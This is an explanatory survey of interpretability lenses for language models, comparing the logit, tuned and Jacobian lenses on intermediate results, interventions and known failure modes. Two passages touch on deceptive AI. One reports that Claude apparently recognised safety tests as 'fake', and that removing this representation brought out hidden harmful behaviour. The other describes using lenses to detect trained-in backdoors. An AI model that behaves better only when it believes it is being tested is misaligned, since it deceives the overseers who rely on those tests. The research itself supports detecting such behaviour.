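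The Jacobian lens assumes that a given direction has similar effects in different texts, rather than that layers share coordinates. It also needs a weak form of persistence, in which what a layer writes may change direction on its way through the network but must still affect the final state. It doesn't need convergence, but it does assume that effects grow in proportion to the size of the change, because it multiplies a whole state by a matrix that describes the effects of small changes.

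None of the lenses requires descent or similar steps.

### Three readings of network Q

In network Q, the toy example from the beginning, the first two layers each add 1 to a hidden third coordinate. The last layer multiplies that coordinate by 1.5 and moves the result to the first coordinate, which is the score for token A. After either of the first two layers, the Jacobian lens therefore adds 1.5 times the third coordinate to the first and drops the third.

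| After layer | State | Logit lens | Jacobian lens | Tuned lens with only a bias |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | (0, 0, 0) | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.95 |
| 1 | (0, 0, 1) | 0.50 | 0.82 | 0.95 |
| 2 | (0, 0, 2) | 0.50 | 0.95 | 0.95 |
| 3 | (3, 0, 0) | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.95 |

The entries are the probabilities that each lens gives token A. After the first layer, the Jacobian lens gives A a score of 1.5, though A's final score is 3. The second layer adds the other 1.5 whatever the state is. This constant has a derivative of zero, so the Jacobian lens leaves it out.

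The last column shows a tuned lens trained on texts where A always wins. With $A_l$ set to zero and $b_l$ to (3, 0, 0), it can match the output perfectly without using the state, even before the first layer has run.

This shortcut fails if an earlier word in the text determines which token is most likely. Suppose that on half of the texts both early layers add (0, 0, −1) instead, so the final state is (−3, 0, 0) and token B is most likely. After the first layer, a tuned lens can match the output exactly by multiplying the third coordinate by 3. The Jacobian lens still multiplies it by 1.5 and gives the most likely token a probability of only 0.82.

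The tuned lens is now the better predictor, but it is wrong about the effect of changing the state. If an experimenter raises the third coordinate from 1 to 2 after the first layer, the final score for A rises from 3 to 4.5. The Jacobian lens correctly shows an increase of 1.5, while the tuned lens shows an increase of 3. In the tuned lens's training texts, the second layer always added the same amount as the first, so the lens includes the second layer's contribution as if it were already in the state.

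### Why Belrose and colleagues replaced the logit lens

Belrose and colleagues introduced the tuned lens in 2023, after finding that the logit lens failed on several models newer than GPT-2. In more than half of the layers of BLOOM and OPT 125M, the logit lens's top guess was often the input token. It also extracted little from the GPT-Neo models. An earlier fix, which kept the model's last layer as part of the lens, had only partly worked.

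The logit lens's readouts were biased even when they looked sensible. Belrose and colleagues averaged each token's probability over many texts and compared the lens's averages with those of the final output. In GPT-Neo-2.7B, the KL divergence between them was 4 to 5 bits at most layers. A divergence of 4 bits means that the lens gives the tokens the model ends up predicting, on a geometric average, a sixteenth of the probability that the final output gives them. By the same measure, the outputs of a small and a large Pythia model differed by 0.0068 bits.

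A bias this large makes it hard to treat successive readouts as beliefs that improve with evidence. A rational belief shouldn't change in a predictable direction, but anyone who knew which tokens the lens underrated could predict that their probabilities would rise in later layers.

Belrose and colleagues give two reasons for the failures, and the tuned lens corrects for each. The remaining layers may add something that is far from zero on average, and $b_l$ adds this average. The states also drift, and $A_l$ corrects for that. To measure drift, they compared the states' covariance matrices, which record how strongly each pair of components varies together, across layers. In Pythia 12B, two components with very large values appeared at layer 4 and dominated the comparison. Without those two, the matrices became steadily less similar as the distance between layers grew. The final layer's matrix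 often differed sharply from those before it.

The covariance would also drift if layers only added new features, so this drift doesn't prove that existing features change direction. A more direct test is to train a tuned lens on one layer and use it on another. In Pythia 12B, this usually raised the loss only modestly, especially between nearby layers. The loss rose more when the two layers' covariance matrices were less similar (a rank correlation of −0.78). So nearby layers seem to share most of their coordinates, and distant layers fewer.

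Lenses transferred less well from layers with the two large components to layers without them than in the opposite direction, probably because lenses trained with those components depended on them. A lens trained on LLaMA 13B also transferred to Vicuna, a chat model made from it, with KL divergence rising by at most 0.3 bits per byte.

Across the models tested, the tuned lens had much lower perplexity and less bias than the logit lens. But a trained map might predict the output from features that the model itself doesn't use. To check for this, Belrose and colleagues searched for the directions that most affected the tuned lens at layer 18 of Pythia 410M. They replaced the state's component along each direction with its average and measured how much the model's own output changed. The directions' effects on the lens and on the model had a rank correlation of 0.89, and no direction was important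 to the lens but unimportant to the model.

They also tested whether changing a hidden state affects the lens's readout and the model's final output in the same way. In Pythia 160M, they took the ten most influential directions at one token and replaced the values along them with values from another text. The changes in the readout and the final output were more alike in later layers, and somewhat more alike for the tuned lens than for the logit lens.

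These tests are evidence that the tuned lens predicts the model's output and, less precisely, how that output responds to changes. They don't show whether the readout describes what the model is computing at a given layer, because they all compare the lens with the final output.

### Searching for known intermediate results

*Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* compares the three lenses on prompts whose intermediate results the researchers knew in advance. The six sets of prompts covered multi-step questions, associations, multilingual prompts, arithmetic with several operations, rhyming poetry and typing errors. Each intermediate result was a single token that was neither in the prompt nor the predicted next token. For example, the prompt "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is" requires the model to identify a spider before it can answer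 8.

For each prompt, the researchers chose one position and checked whether the intermediate result was among a lens's top $k$ tokens at any layer. They repeated this for many values of $k$ and combined the results into a score, which is 1 if the lens ranks the intermediate result first at some layer for every prompt.

The Jacobian lens scored highest on all six sets. Its lead over the logit lens was small on multi-step questions and associations but substantial on the other four. The tuned lens came last. It recovered almost nothing on associations and poetry, where the next token was a full stop or a line break. A lens that predicts the next token well should show that token.

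The three lenses gave different readings on a multi-step question. To answer "red", the model first had to work out that the question was about Mars. The Jacobian lens showed "color", then "Mars", then "red". The tuned lens showed "red" from 38% of the way through the network onward, with "Mars" only at lower ranks in some layers. The logit lens showed "Mars" and "red" in the upper layers but fragments such as "vah" below 58% depth.

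The Jacobian lens can also show several steps of a calculation in order. On the prompt "calc: ( 4 + 17 ) * 2 + 7 =", the lens's top readout for Claude Opus 4.5 was first 21, then 42 about eight percent of the network's depth later. The answer, 49, became the top readout only in the last layers.

A test on a much smaller model provides some independent support, though it used only one prompt. *J-Space* (2026) applied the Jacobian and logit lenses to Gemma 3 4B, which has 34 layers, with a prompt about the animal that spins webs. "Spiders" appeared in the Jacobian lens at layer 21 and was the top token from layer 22 to 24. "Spider" appeared in the logit lens only after layer 26.

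### Does the model use what the lens shows?

A word that a lens decodes may play no role in the model's computation. Each lens assigns every token a direction at each layer, given by the token's row of $W_U A_l$. To test whether the model uses an intermediate result that a lens decodes, the researchers removed the state's component along its direction and measured how much the output changed. On the multi-step questions, removing the Jacobian lens's direction changed the output about twice as much, in KL divergence, as removing the logit or tuned lens's direction.

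This result partly follows from how the Jacobian lens works. It selects directions by their average effect on the final state, so removing them should have a large effect.

Swapping is a better test because it has to produce a specific wrong answer. The researchers measured how much of the state lay along the directions for two tokens, such as "spider" and "ant", and exchanged the two amounts without changing the rest of the state. After this swap, Claude Sonnet 4.5 answered 6 instead of 8. On 50 two-step questions, swaps with the Jacobian lens produced the intended answer in 54% of trials for Claude Haiku 4.5 and 70% for both Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5. The logit and tuned lenses did substantially worse in all three models.

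Swapping the intermediate results took effect about 17 percent earlier than swapping the answers themselves, which suggests that the model uses "spider" before it has computed "8". If the first swap worked only because the direction for "spider" happened to contain some of the direction for "8", both swaps should take effect at the same depth.

The researchers also built a direction for each intermediate result without using the lens, by averaging the model's states over prompts that implied the result in different ways. They then split each direction into a part made up of 25 Jacobian-lens directions and a remainder. The lens part typically contained only 10% to 15% of the variance, yet swapping it changed the answer as intended in 61% of 90 questions. Swapping the remainder did so in 28%, and in only 6% when they also held the lens part fixed so that later layers couldn't restore the concept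 there.

This is stronger evidence than the ablation because the original direction didn't come from the lens. But even in the larger models, the swap didn't produce the expected answer on about a third of the two-step questions, so in those cases intervening on the lens's direction didn't adequately control what the model was using.

### The best predictor and its constant

Ranking the readouts by how closely they matched the model's final output reversed the order. The tuned lens was the best at every depth. The Jacobian lens was the worst, with a higher KL divergence than the uncorrected logit lens through most of the network.

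In the first third of the network, the tuned lens's advantage over the logit lens came almost entirely from its constant, $b_l$, which is the same for every text. The two lenses' directions for the same token had a cosine of about 0.9 in those layers, and without $b_l$ their readouts were nearly identical, so the trained matrix did almost nothing. The tuned lens's readout still varies with the state, as the logit lens's does, so *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* goes slightly too far when it concludes that the lens is ignoring its input.

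The lens's training procedure might contribute to this. Belrose and colleagues start each matrix at the identity and train for only 250 steps. If the comparison used a similar procedure, a matrix could be close to the identity because there was little to improve, or because training ended before the matrix had moved far from its starting point.

The constant might also explain the common words that Gupta and colleagues found in the tuned lens's early readouts. They studied other models, so testing this would require removing the constant from their lenses. The constant may also account for some of the successful transfer between early layers, since a constant that predicts the average output is equally useful at any layer.

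Further up the network, the lenses' readouts gradually become more similar. Between 38% and 58% of depth, the cosine between the Jacobian and logit lenses' directions rises from near zero to about 0.7, but their top tokens rarely match. This is where the Jacobian lens most often shows intermediate results that the logit lens misses. From 62% to 92%, the readouts of the Jacobian and logit lenses converge, while the tuned lens keeps showing the eventual output. In the last few layers, all three show the next token.

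### Why predicting the output hides the computation

The tuned lens is trained only to predict the model's final output from each layer's state. If a lens could do this perfectly from the first layer onward, its readout would be the same at every layer and would not show how the model reached its answer.

Suppose a middle state contains "spider" but not yet "8". A readout that gives "spider" a probability of 0.9 and "8" a probability of 0.01 describes that state well but predicts the output "8" very poorly, with a loss of 4.6. Training would push a tuned lens away from this readout and toward "8" if anything in the state, such as the word "legs" in the question, made 8 a good guess.

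The Jacobian lens can show "spider" instead of "8" because it averages over texts. In this question, strengthening the spider direction makes the model more likely to write "8", so a derivative computed on this prompt alone would point to the answer. But suppose that in 90% of texts the same direction makes the model more likely to write "spider", and that the effects are equally large. The average then gives "spider" a weight of 0.9 and "8" a weight of 0.1, so the lens shows "spider" here as well. Dehaene, Naccache and colleagues (2026), in *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, call the averaging "the conceptual heart of the method" because it separates what the model is generally ready to output from what happens to affect the output in one text.

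The survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) makes a similar distinction in its headings, describing the logit lens as "tracing predictions through depth" and the Jacobian lens as "decoding computational dispositions".

The choice of lens can therefore decide whether a model appears to refine its answer. On the Mars question, the tuned lens shows early convergence, with "red" in place before the middle of the network. The Jacobian lens shows multi-step composition, with "Mars" as the intermediate result. The swaps support composition for questions of this kind. But the researchers chose these prompts because they require an intermediate result, so the comparison can't show how often ordinary text requires one.

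A KL curve from the Jacobian lens is a poor test of convergence. A high KL divergence might mean that the model hasn't settled on an answer, or only that the lens is showing something other than the model's current answer.

### What survives the averaging?

The average of many derivatives need not resemble any one of them. Ostrow, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *A Mathematical Theory of the Jacobian Lens*, confirmed this in four open models and worked out which directions the average favours. For a direction $v$ of length 1, they split the strength of the lens's response into three factors:

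$$\|A_l v\| = a(v)\,\rho_\tau(v)\,\rho_c(v)$$

The magnitude $a$ is the average size of the direction's effect on the final states. The other two factors lie between 0 and 1. Lag coherence, $\rho_\tau$, is high if the direction affects the next token and later tokens in the same way, and context coherence, $\rho_c$, is high if the direction has the same effect in different texts.

Suppose a direction always has an effect of size 2. If the effect has the same sign in every text, the lens shows a strength of 2. If the sign is reversed in a quarter of texts, the strength drops to 1. If it is reversed in half of them, the direction disappears from the lens, even though its effect in each text is as large as before.

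The lens should therefore favour information that stays the same for many tokens, such as a document's topic, over grammatical information that changes from word to word. It could also miss an intermediate result that the model uses in only one kind of text. A direction can have a high response without accounting for much variance, which fits the finding that a few Jacobian-lens directions combined never account for more than 10% of the variance in Claude's states.

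On new text, the lens's strongest directions were more coherent than random ones in all four models. Ostrow and colleagues also trained small two-layer transformers on sequences generated by three hidden variables. Depending on the experiment, the variables differed in how long they lasted, how fast they changed or how consistently the tokens expressed them. The lens mostly ranked the variables in the order the theory predicted, though less cleanly when they differed in consistency.

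In *Short Horizons and Sparse Concepts* (2026), Yan, Ding and colleagues offer another account, in which the average derivative approximates the best linear prediction of future final states. They show that the average derivative equals the slope of that prediction if the states are Gaussian (normally distributed). Ostrow and colleagues object that transformer states are far from Gaussian, since a few components can be orders of magnitude larger than the rest.

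As a one-dimensional example, suppose the state $h$ has mean 0 and variance 1, and the remaining layers compute $h^3$, whose derivative is $3h^2$. If $h$ is Gaussian, the average derivative and the slope of the best-fitting line are both 3. If $h$ is 1 or −1 with equal probability, the average derivative is still 3, but the slope is 1. Even with Gaussian states, the best linear prediction usually includes a constant term, which the Jacobian lens lacks.

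Yan and colleagues acknowledge this source of error, along with the error from treating nonlinear layers as linear. In Qwen3-8B, both shrank toward the output, which is one explanation for the lens's failure in early layers. They also found that a small share of position pairs, each made up of a source token and a token it affects, produced most of the total effect. They rebuilt the lens from different subsets of pairs and tested it on the same six kinds of prompt:

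| Pairs included | Final layers predicting the next token | Places showing an intermediate result |
|---|---|---|
| All | 0.94 | 18.7 |
| Strongest 20% | 1.00 | 22.1 |
| Strongest 1% | 0.98 | 16.5 |
| Same position only | 1.00 | 17.1 |
| Different positions only | 0.63 | 15.0 |

The middle column counts the consecutive layers, ending with the last, whose top readout was the actual next token. The last column counts the layer and position combinations where an intermediate result was among the top ten tokens. Keeping only the strongest 20% of pairs helped, so some of the average is noise. Pairs within a single position recovered nearly as many intermediate results as the full lens, so much of what the lens shows in this model doesn't depend on including later tokens.

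The Jacobian lens may not describe changes the model normally goes through. The states that ordinary text produces at a layer lie near a curved surface, and *How to track your tangent space* (2026) splits the lens's derivatives into a part along that surface and a part at right angles to it. Much of the lens's explanatory power came from the second part, although the researchers had expected it to come from the first and states don't normally move off the surface. However, a direction that leaves a curved surface at one point can run along it at another, so the average of the derivatives may still describe changes that occur somewhere in ordinary text.

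### What the Jacobian lens leaves out

The lens has one direction for each token in the vocabulary, so it can't directly name a concept that takes several tokens. "Prompt injection", for example, appears as "prompt" and "injection", and the reader has to connect them. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* suggests that this limitation explains some of the failed swaps, because swaps tended to fail when the lens had shown the original concept only weakly.

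The readout is also an unordered list, so "spider", "legs" and "eight" might appear together without any sign of how the model relates them. Some readouts make no sense to people, and the researchers don't know whether these contain noise or concepts they failed to recognise. They also don't know whether the first third of the network, where the lens finds little, holds anything the model could put into words.

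The number of tokens in a readout can overstate how many distinct ideas the network is representing. The researchers estimated that about 25 Jacobian-lens directions are meaningfully active at once in the middle of the network. Dehaene and colleagues replied that many of these tokens are redundant or describe aspects of the same thing, and later analyses found only one or two coherent ideas per layer and about six in total. Anthropic invited this review and discussed it with the reviewers before the paper was final. Neel Nanda, who leads language model interpretability at Google DeepMind, contributed a replication of some of the findings on an open-weight model to the same collection.

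*Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses* found another weakness when it used the Jacobian lens to look for backdoors, hidden behaviours that someone has trained into a model. It decoded the differences between the altered model's weights and the original's, looking for a word that named the behaviour. The Jacobian lens gave that word a better median rank across layers than the logit lens did in 10 of 12 settings. But it rarely gave a better rank when the results from all layers were combined, because it raised the same unrelated tokens in many layers. Agreement between layers is therefore weaker evidence than it looks, since the lens can repeat the same error across them.

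The J++-lens, a refinement by Ayonrinde and Lindsey, addresses some of this noise. It sorts each layer's states into eight clusters, averages the derivatives within each cluster, and combines the eight averages with weights that can be negative. It ranked the backdoor word higher than the Jacobian lens did in 11 of the 12 settings. However, it fits the weights using tasks with known intermediate results. The Jacobian lens wasn't fitted to find intermediate results, so its success at finding them was more surprising. A fair test of the J++-lens needs kinds of intermediate results that it wasn't fitted to find.

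## When does a lens reading mislead, and how can it be checked?

A lens always returns a ranked list of tokens, even when none of them describes anything in the state. Many misleading readings come from relying on one of the five tests in a model or layer where that test fails.

### Common words that look like an early answer

A model can seem to converge early because the lens is biased toward common tokens. A lens that ignored the hidden state and always listed the ten most common tokens would include the right next token about a quarter of the time.

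An amateur replication from 2026 shows how large this effect can be. Its author fitted the Jacobian lens to GPT-2 small and compared it with the logit lens on 60 prompts, by how highly each lens ranked the model's final predicted token. The logit lens did better at all 11 layers. At the earliest layer, its median rank for that token was 43 out of 50,257, compared with 2,759 for the Jacobian lens.

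But GPT-2's final step adds the same constant to every readout, and the constant favours common tokens. Without it, the median rank worsened to 910 for the logit lens and to 40,992 for the Jacobian lens, which is worse than the median of about 25,000 that a random ordering would give. Most of the logit lens's early success therefore came from the constant.

The author then kept only the largest 1% of the entries in the Jacobian lens's matrices. This trimmed lens beat the logit lens at 7 of the 11 layers, but the win was an artefact. Over all the prompts, the trimmed lens had only nine different top guesses, all filler such as commas and spaces. The entries that were kept came from two components of GPT-2's residual stream that have very large values.

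The replication is weak evidence against the Jacobian lens in general. It covers only GPT-2 small and medium, and the author fitted the lens on 30 text sequences, later 150, instead of the original 1,000. The logit lens also works unusually well on GPT-2, while Belrose and colleagues found that it fails on several newer models. The Jacobian lens isn't designed to match the next token, and it did this worse than the logit lens in Claude too. But in the replication it also did worse at predicting tokens further ahead, where it should have had an advantage.

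### Content that no single token describes

Some states have content that the output vocabulary describes poorly. A vision-language model turns each patch of an image into a vector, called a visual token, and feeds it to a language model in place of a word embedding. *LATENTLENS* (Krojer, Nayak and colleagues, 2026) tested how well different lenses read these vectors.

Their own method doesn't use the unembedding. It stores the language model's states for words in about three million image captions, then finds the five stored states most similar to that of a visual token. GPT-5 judged whether any of the five words fitted the image. On average over 15 models, it accepted the words for 68% of visual tokens with this method and 24% with the logit lens. The tuned lens barely helped in one of the four models tested and did worse in the other three:

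| Image encoder | Language model | LatentLens | Tuned lens | Logit lens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | OLMo 7B | 72% | 25% | 34% |
| SigLIP | Qwen2 7B | 74% | 7% | 11% |
| SigLIP | Llama 3 8B | 62% | 9% | 7% |
| DINOv2 | Llama 3 8B | 77% | 6% | 7% |

Visual tokens fail the test of shared coordinates. Even before the first layer, they most resemble the states that text produces in the middle of the network, such as at layers 8 to 16. The tuned lens's trained correction doesn't solve this, because it learns to match the model's final output, which at an image patch is a prediction of the next token. For a patch showing the word "couch", LatentLens returned "couch" and the logit lens returned "potato".

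The 68% needs a baseline, because the judge also accepted words for related ideas or for things elsewhere in the image. When Krojer and colleagues trained a model only to say whether an object was at the top or bottom of an image, about 38% of its visual tokens still counted as interpretable because of a few generic words such as "background" and "upper".

LatentLens has a version of the common-word problem too. An update from November 2026 reports that in three models, a few stored states were the nearest neighbours of most visual tokens, whatever the image showed. Here the artefact had lowered the scores, and correcting for it raised them to roughly 50–80% at all layers.

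### Features that may not last

A lens reading can be accurate at one layer and out of date at the next, because what a layer writes doesn't always persist. In five model families, layers reverse part of what the previous layer wrote. Patrawala and colleagues suggest that this has consequences for three tools.

A sparse autoencoder rewrites a state as a sum of a few directions, called features, from a large learned dictionary. If its input comes from only one layer, it can't distinguish features that will last from those the next layer will remove. Patrawala and colleagues think this could explain why, in a 2024 study, more than half of the active features had little or nothing to do with the text.

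Steering means adding a feature's direction to the state to change the model's behaviour. The direction sometimes has to be added at up to ten times the feature's highest natural strength, perhaps because the next layer counteracts the addition.

A transcoder uses sparse features to predict a layer's output from its input, so it can represent a correction as a response to that input. This might explain why transcoders produce more interpretable features than sparse autoencoders.

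Patrawala and colleagues tested none of these three consequences. Their experiments support only the starting point, that the next layer opposes part of an update. They also found that this opposition starts to weaken once the update is more than doubled.

Dam and Gopalakrishnan's results weaken the argument about sparse autoencoders, because if layers damp helpful and harmful content equally, the partial removal of a feature isn't a sign that the feature was wrong.

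Damping would still weaken steering, but a typical amount is too small to explain a factor of ten. If the next layer removes a fifth of the added vector, making the vector 1.25 times as strong compensates for the loss. A factor of nine would require ten layers in a row to remove a fifth each, but only the next layer systematically opposed the vector. A better explanation is that the next layer completely cancels some directions. Amplifying such a direction has no effect while the layer's response stays proportional to it, but can work once the response falls short of that proportion.

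The opposite mistake is to dismiss a feature because its readout makes no sense. Lee, Bang and colleagues (2026), in *Query Lens*, explain this with the product of the later layers' responses:

$$\prod_k (I + J_k) = I + \sum_k J_k + \dots$$

Here $J_k$ is the Jacobian of layer $k$'s update. The logit lens keeps only $I$, the feature's direct path to the output. The remaining terms describe how later layers respond to the feature. When Lee and colleagues included these terms, they found coherent sets of tokens for features that were unreadable with the logit lens. A feature can affect the output only through later layers, as the third coordinate does in network Q.

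### Stopping at an earlier layer

Some tools, such as early exit, rely on the sequence of readouts across layers. Early exit saves computation by stopping before the last layer. *Controlling the Risk of Corrupted Contexts for Language Models via Early-Exiting* describes a version in which the model decodes its state after each layer and stops as soon as the top answer's probability passes a threshold. This requires the readouts to converge on the final answer before the last layer. Unless developers train the model or its exits for early exit, the intermediate layers must also use the same coordinates as the last layer.

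Wei, Du and colleagues (2026), in *The Diminishing Returns of Early-Exit Decoding in Modern LLMs*, gave early exit an unfair advantage by letting it see the final logits in advance. It stopped when the cosine between the current and final logits passed a threshold. They chose the threshold that skipped the most layers for a loss of at most about five points of accuracy. These are the average shares of layers skipped:

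| Model | MMLU | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 4.69% | 2.13% |
| Llama 3 8B | 0.18% | 0.04% |
| Llama 4 Scout | 0.32% | 0.18% |
| Qwen2 7B | 0% | 0% |
| Qwen3 8B | 0.10% | 0.62% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 7.26% | 4.48% |

In Llama 2, 4.69% is 1.5 of the 32 layers. Wei and colleagues treat these results as upper bounds, but a better stopping rule could skip more layers. For example, the logits (1, 0, −1) and (1, −1, 0) favour the same token but have a cosine similarity of only 0.5, so a strict similarity threshold would reject a correct early answer.

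They also conclude that early exit is still promising for models above 20 billion parameters that use all their parameters for every token. They base this on a score that combines the layers skipped with the similarity to the final output, but the score poorly reflects how many layers a model can skip. It is 0.52 for Llama 2 7B and 0.51 for Qwen3 8B, although Llama 2 could skip nearly 50 times as many layers on MMLU. GPT-OSS-20B, which did best, uses only some of its parameters for each token, so it isn't one of the models their conclusion covers.

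Extra training can make early exits much more useful, as LayerSkip showed, so these results mainly count against stopping early in models as released.

### Contrasting an early layer with the last

DoLa, which Chuang and colleagues introduced in 2023, uses the path of readouts to make answers more factual. It assumes that facts enter the prediction late, so a token whose probability grows between an early layer and the output is more likely to be true. Among tokens that the final output considers plausible, it scores each token $x$ by

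$$\log \frac{p_L(x)}{q_e(x)}$$

where $p_L$ is the final output and $q_e$ is the logit lens's readout at an early layer. Suppose token A rises from 0.4 to 0.5 and token B from 0.1 to 0.3. A is still more likely, but B has the higher score, 1.10 against 0.22, so DoLa prefers B.

DoLa depends on tempting wrong answers being present in early layers and right answers gaining on them later, which is a stronger condition than a gradual approach to the output. If a wrong answer and the right one have the same probability at the early layer, DoLa subtracts the same amount from both scores and their order doesn't change.

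Da Silva, Sethuraman and colleagues (2025), in *Steering off Course*, found that this is close to what happens. In the models they examined, the probabilities of right and wrong answers both started low and began to rise at the same layer. They also tested DoLa in ten models on TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions. With the best settings they found, accuracy rose from 26% to 32% in the first Llama model and from 23% to 26% in Pythia. It didn't change in five models and fell in the other three, by up to five points in Qwen2 72B.

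Part of the gain first reported for DoLa on Llama came from a scoring error. On a related measure, the original result was 64% with DoLa and 41% without it. The DoLa result fell to 52% when Da Silva and colleagues turned the scores into proper probabilities.

DoLa's way of choosing the early layer may add to the problem. For each token, it picks the candidate layer whose readout differs most from the final output (*Attention-Guided Layer Selection for Contrastive Decoding in Large Language Models*, 2026), which could just be the layer the logit lens reads worst. According to *PruneCD* (2025), DoLa often chooses the earliest layer available, which makes the contrast uninformative. *PruneCD* instead compares the full model with a copy that lacks a few layers. The copy's states still pass through the last layers, so the method doesn't rely on the logit lens to read a middle state.

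### Detecting errors and hidden beliefs

A lens can help detect wrong answers only if they develop differently from right ones across the layers. Wrong answers tend to settle slightly later, but the link is too weak to be of much use.

Detectors of hidden belief are meant to find an answer the model has reached but not yet written. Li, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *When Reasoning Traces Become Performative*, applied the logit lens at each step of nine models' written reasoning. They counted a model as committed once the correct answer's probability passed 0.3. This measure matched whether the answer had already appeared in the text on only 61.9% of steps. In most mismatches, the model kept writing after the lens reading had stabilised.

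The best evidence for this interpretation comes from an intervention rather than a lens reading. When Li and colleagues replaced the text of such steps, final accuracy barely changed, so the models weren't relying on that text. The tuned lens also agreed with the logit lens at least 99.2% of the time, but this is weaker evidence because the tuned lens learns to predict the same output that the logit lens approximates. Patchscopes, which has the model describe a state in another prompt, agreed on about 75% of steps.

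The method can't yet be used as a general detector of belief, because it requires the correct answer in advance and doesn't detect when a model commits to a wrong one. The threshold can also be too low. When a question has two possible answers, a readout that gives each a probability of 0.5 already counts as committed.

The Jacobian lens depends less on the refinement picture, because it looks for concepts the model might express later rather than drafts of the answer. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* reports that in safety tests on Claude, the lens gave readouts such as "fake" and "fictional", which suggested that the model recognised the test. Removing these representations sometimes brought out harmful behaviour that had been hidden. This change in behaviour is much better evidence that the model recognised the test than the words alone.

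A detector that uses readouts from every layer should also beat one that uses only the output. In *What do your logits know?*, Fedzechkina, Gualdoni and colleagues (2026) asked vision-language models whether an image contained a certain object. They then trained probes to recover details that the question hadn't mentioned, such as the object's size or material. The probes recovered about as much about the object from the highest final logits as from the tuned lens's readouts across all layers, although they generally recovered more about the rest of the image from the readouts.

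### Checking one reading

Suppose a 40-layer model is completing "The capital of the country shaped like a boot is", and a lens shows "Italy" at layer 20. The model may first identify Italy and then look up Rome, but the lens reading alone doesn't establish this. Five checks can test it.

The first check is to compare the reading with the lens's output at the same layer for unrelated prompts and for a shuffled version of the same prompt. Subtracting the lens's average logits over many texts then shows how much of the reading is due to this prompt. If "Italy" has a logit of 9 here and 8.8 on average, the prompt accounts for only 0.2 of it. If "Italy" is just as strong in the shuffled prompt, it may come from a loose association with "boot" and "country".

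The next check uses questions with known intermediate results, such as "The capital of the country where sumo began is", for which the intermediate result is "Japan". The right country should appear in the readouts more often than countries taken from the other questions. Choosing the layer and position on one set of questions and testing them on another guards against accidental hits, which are likely in a wide search. With ten words and 40 layers, the boot question gives about 400 readouts. If each had an independent 0.5% chance of listing "Italy" by accident, the chance of at least one accidental hit would be 87%.

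Checking a reading with a second lens helps if the two lenses make different assumptions. For example, a tuned lens might show "Rome" at layer 20 while a Jacobian lens shows "Italy". These readings wouldn't contradict each other, because the tuned lens is trained to predict the model's final output, but they would leave open whether the model has already found the answer by that layer.

One way to test whether the model uses "Italy" is to swap the state's components along the lens's directions for "Italy" and "Japan". If the model uses "Italy", its answer should change to "Tokyo". Losing "Rome" is not enough, because almost any large disturbance could cause that. Swapping two unrelated countries, or making an equally large change in a random direction, should leave "Rome" in place. If the swap fails, the model may still be using "Italy", because later layers can restore what an experimenter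 removes and the lens's direction may capture only part of the concept.

The final check is to repeat the reading and the swap at neighbouring layers. If "Italy" disappears at layer 21, the next layer may have erased it. If it stays for many layers, that alone is weak evidence that the reading is correct, since the Jacobian lens can repeat the same error across layers. The swap is more informative because it should stop working once the model has looked up the capital, even if the lens still shows "Italy".
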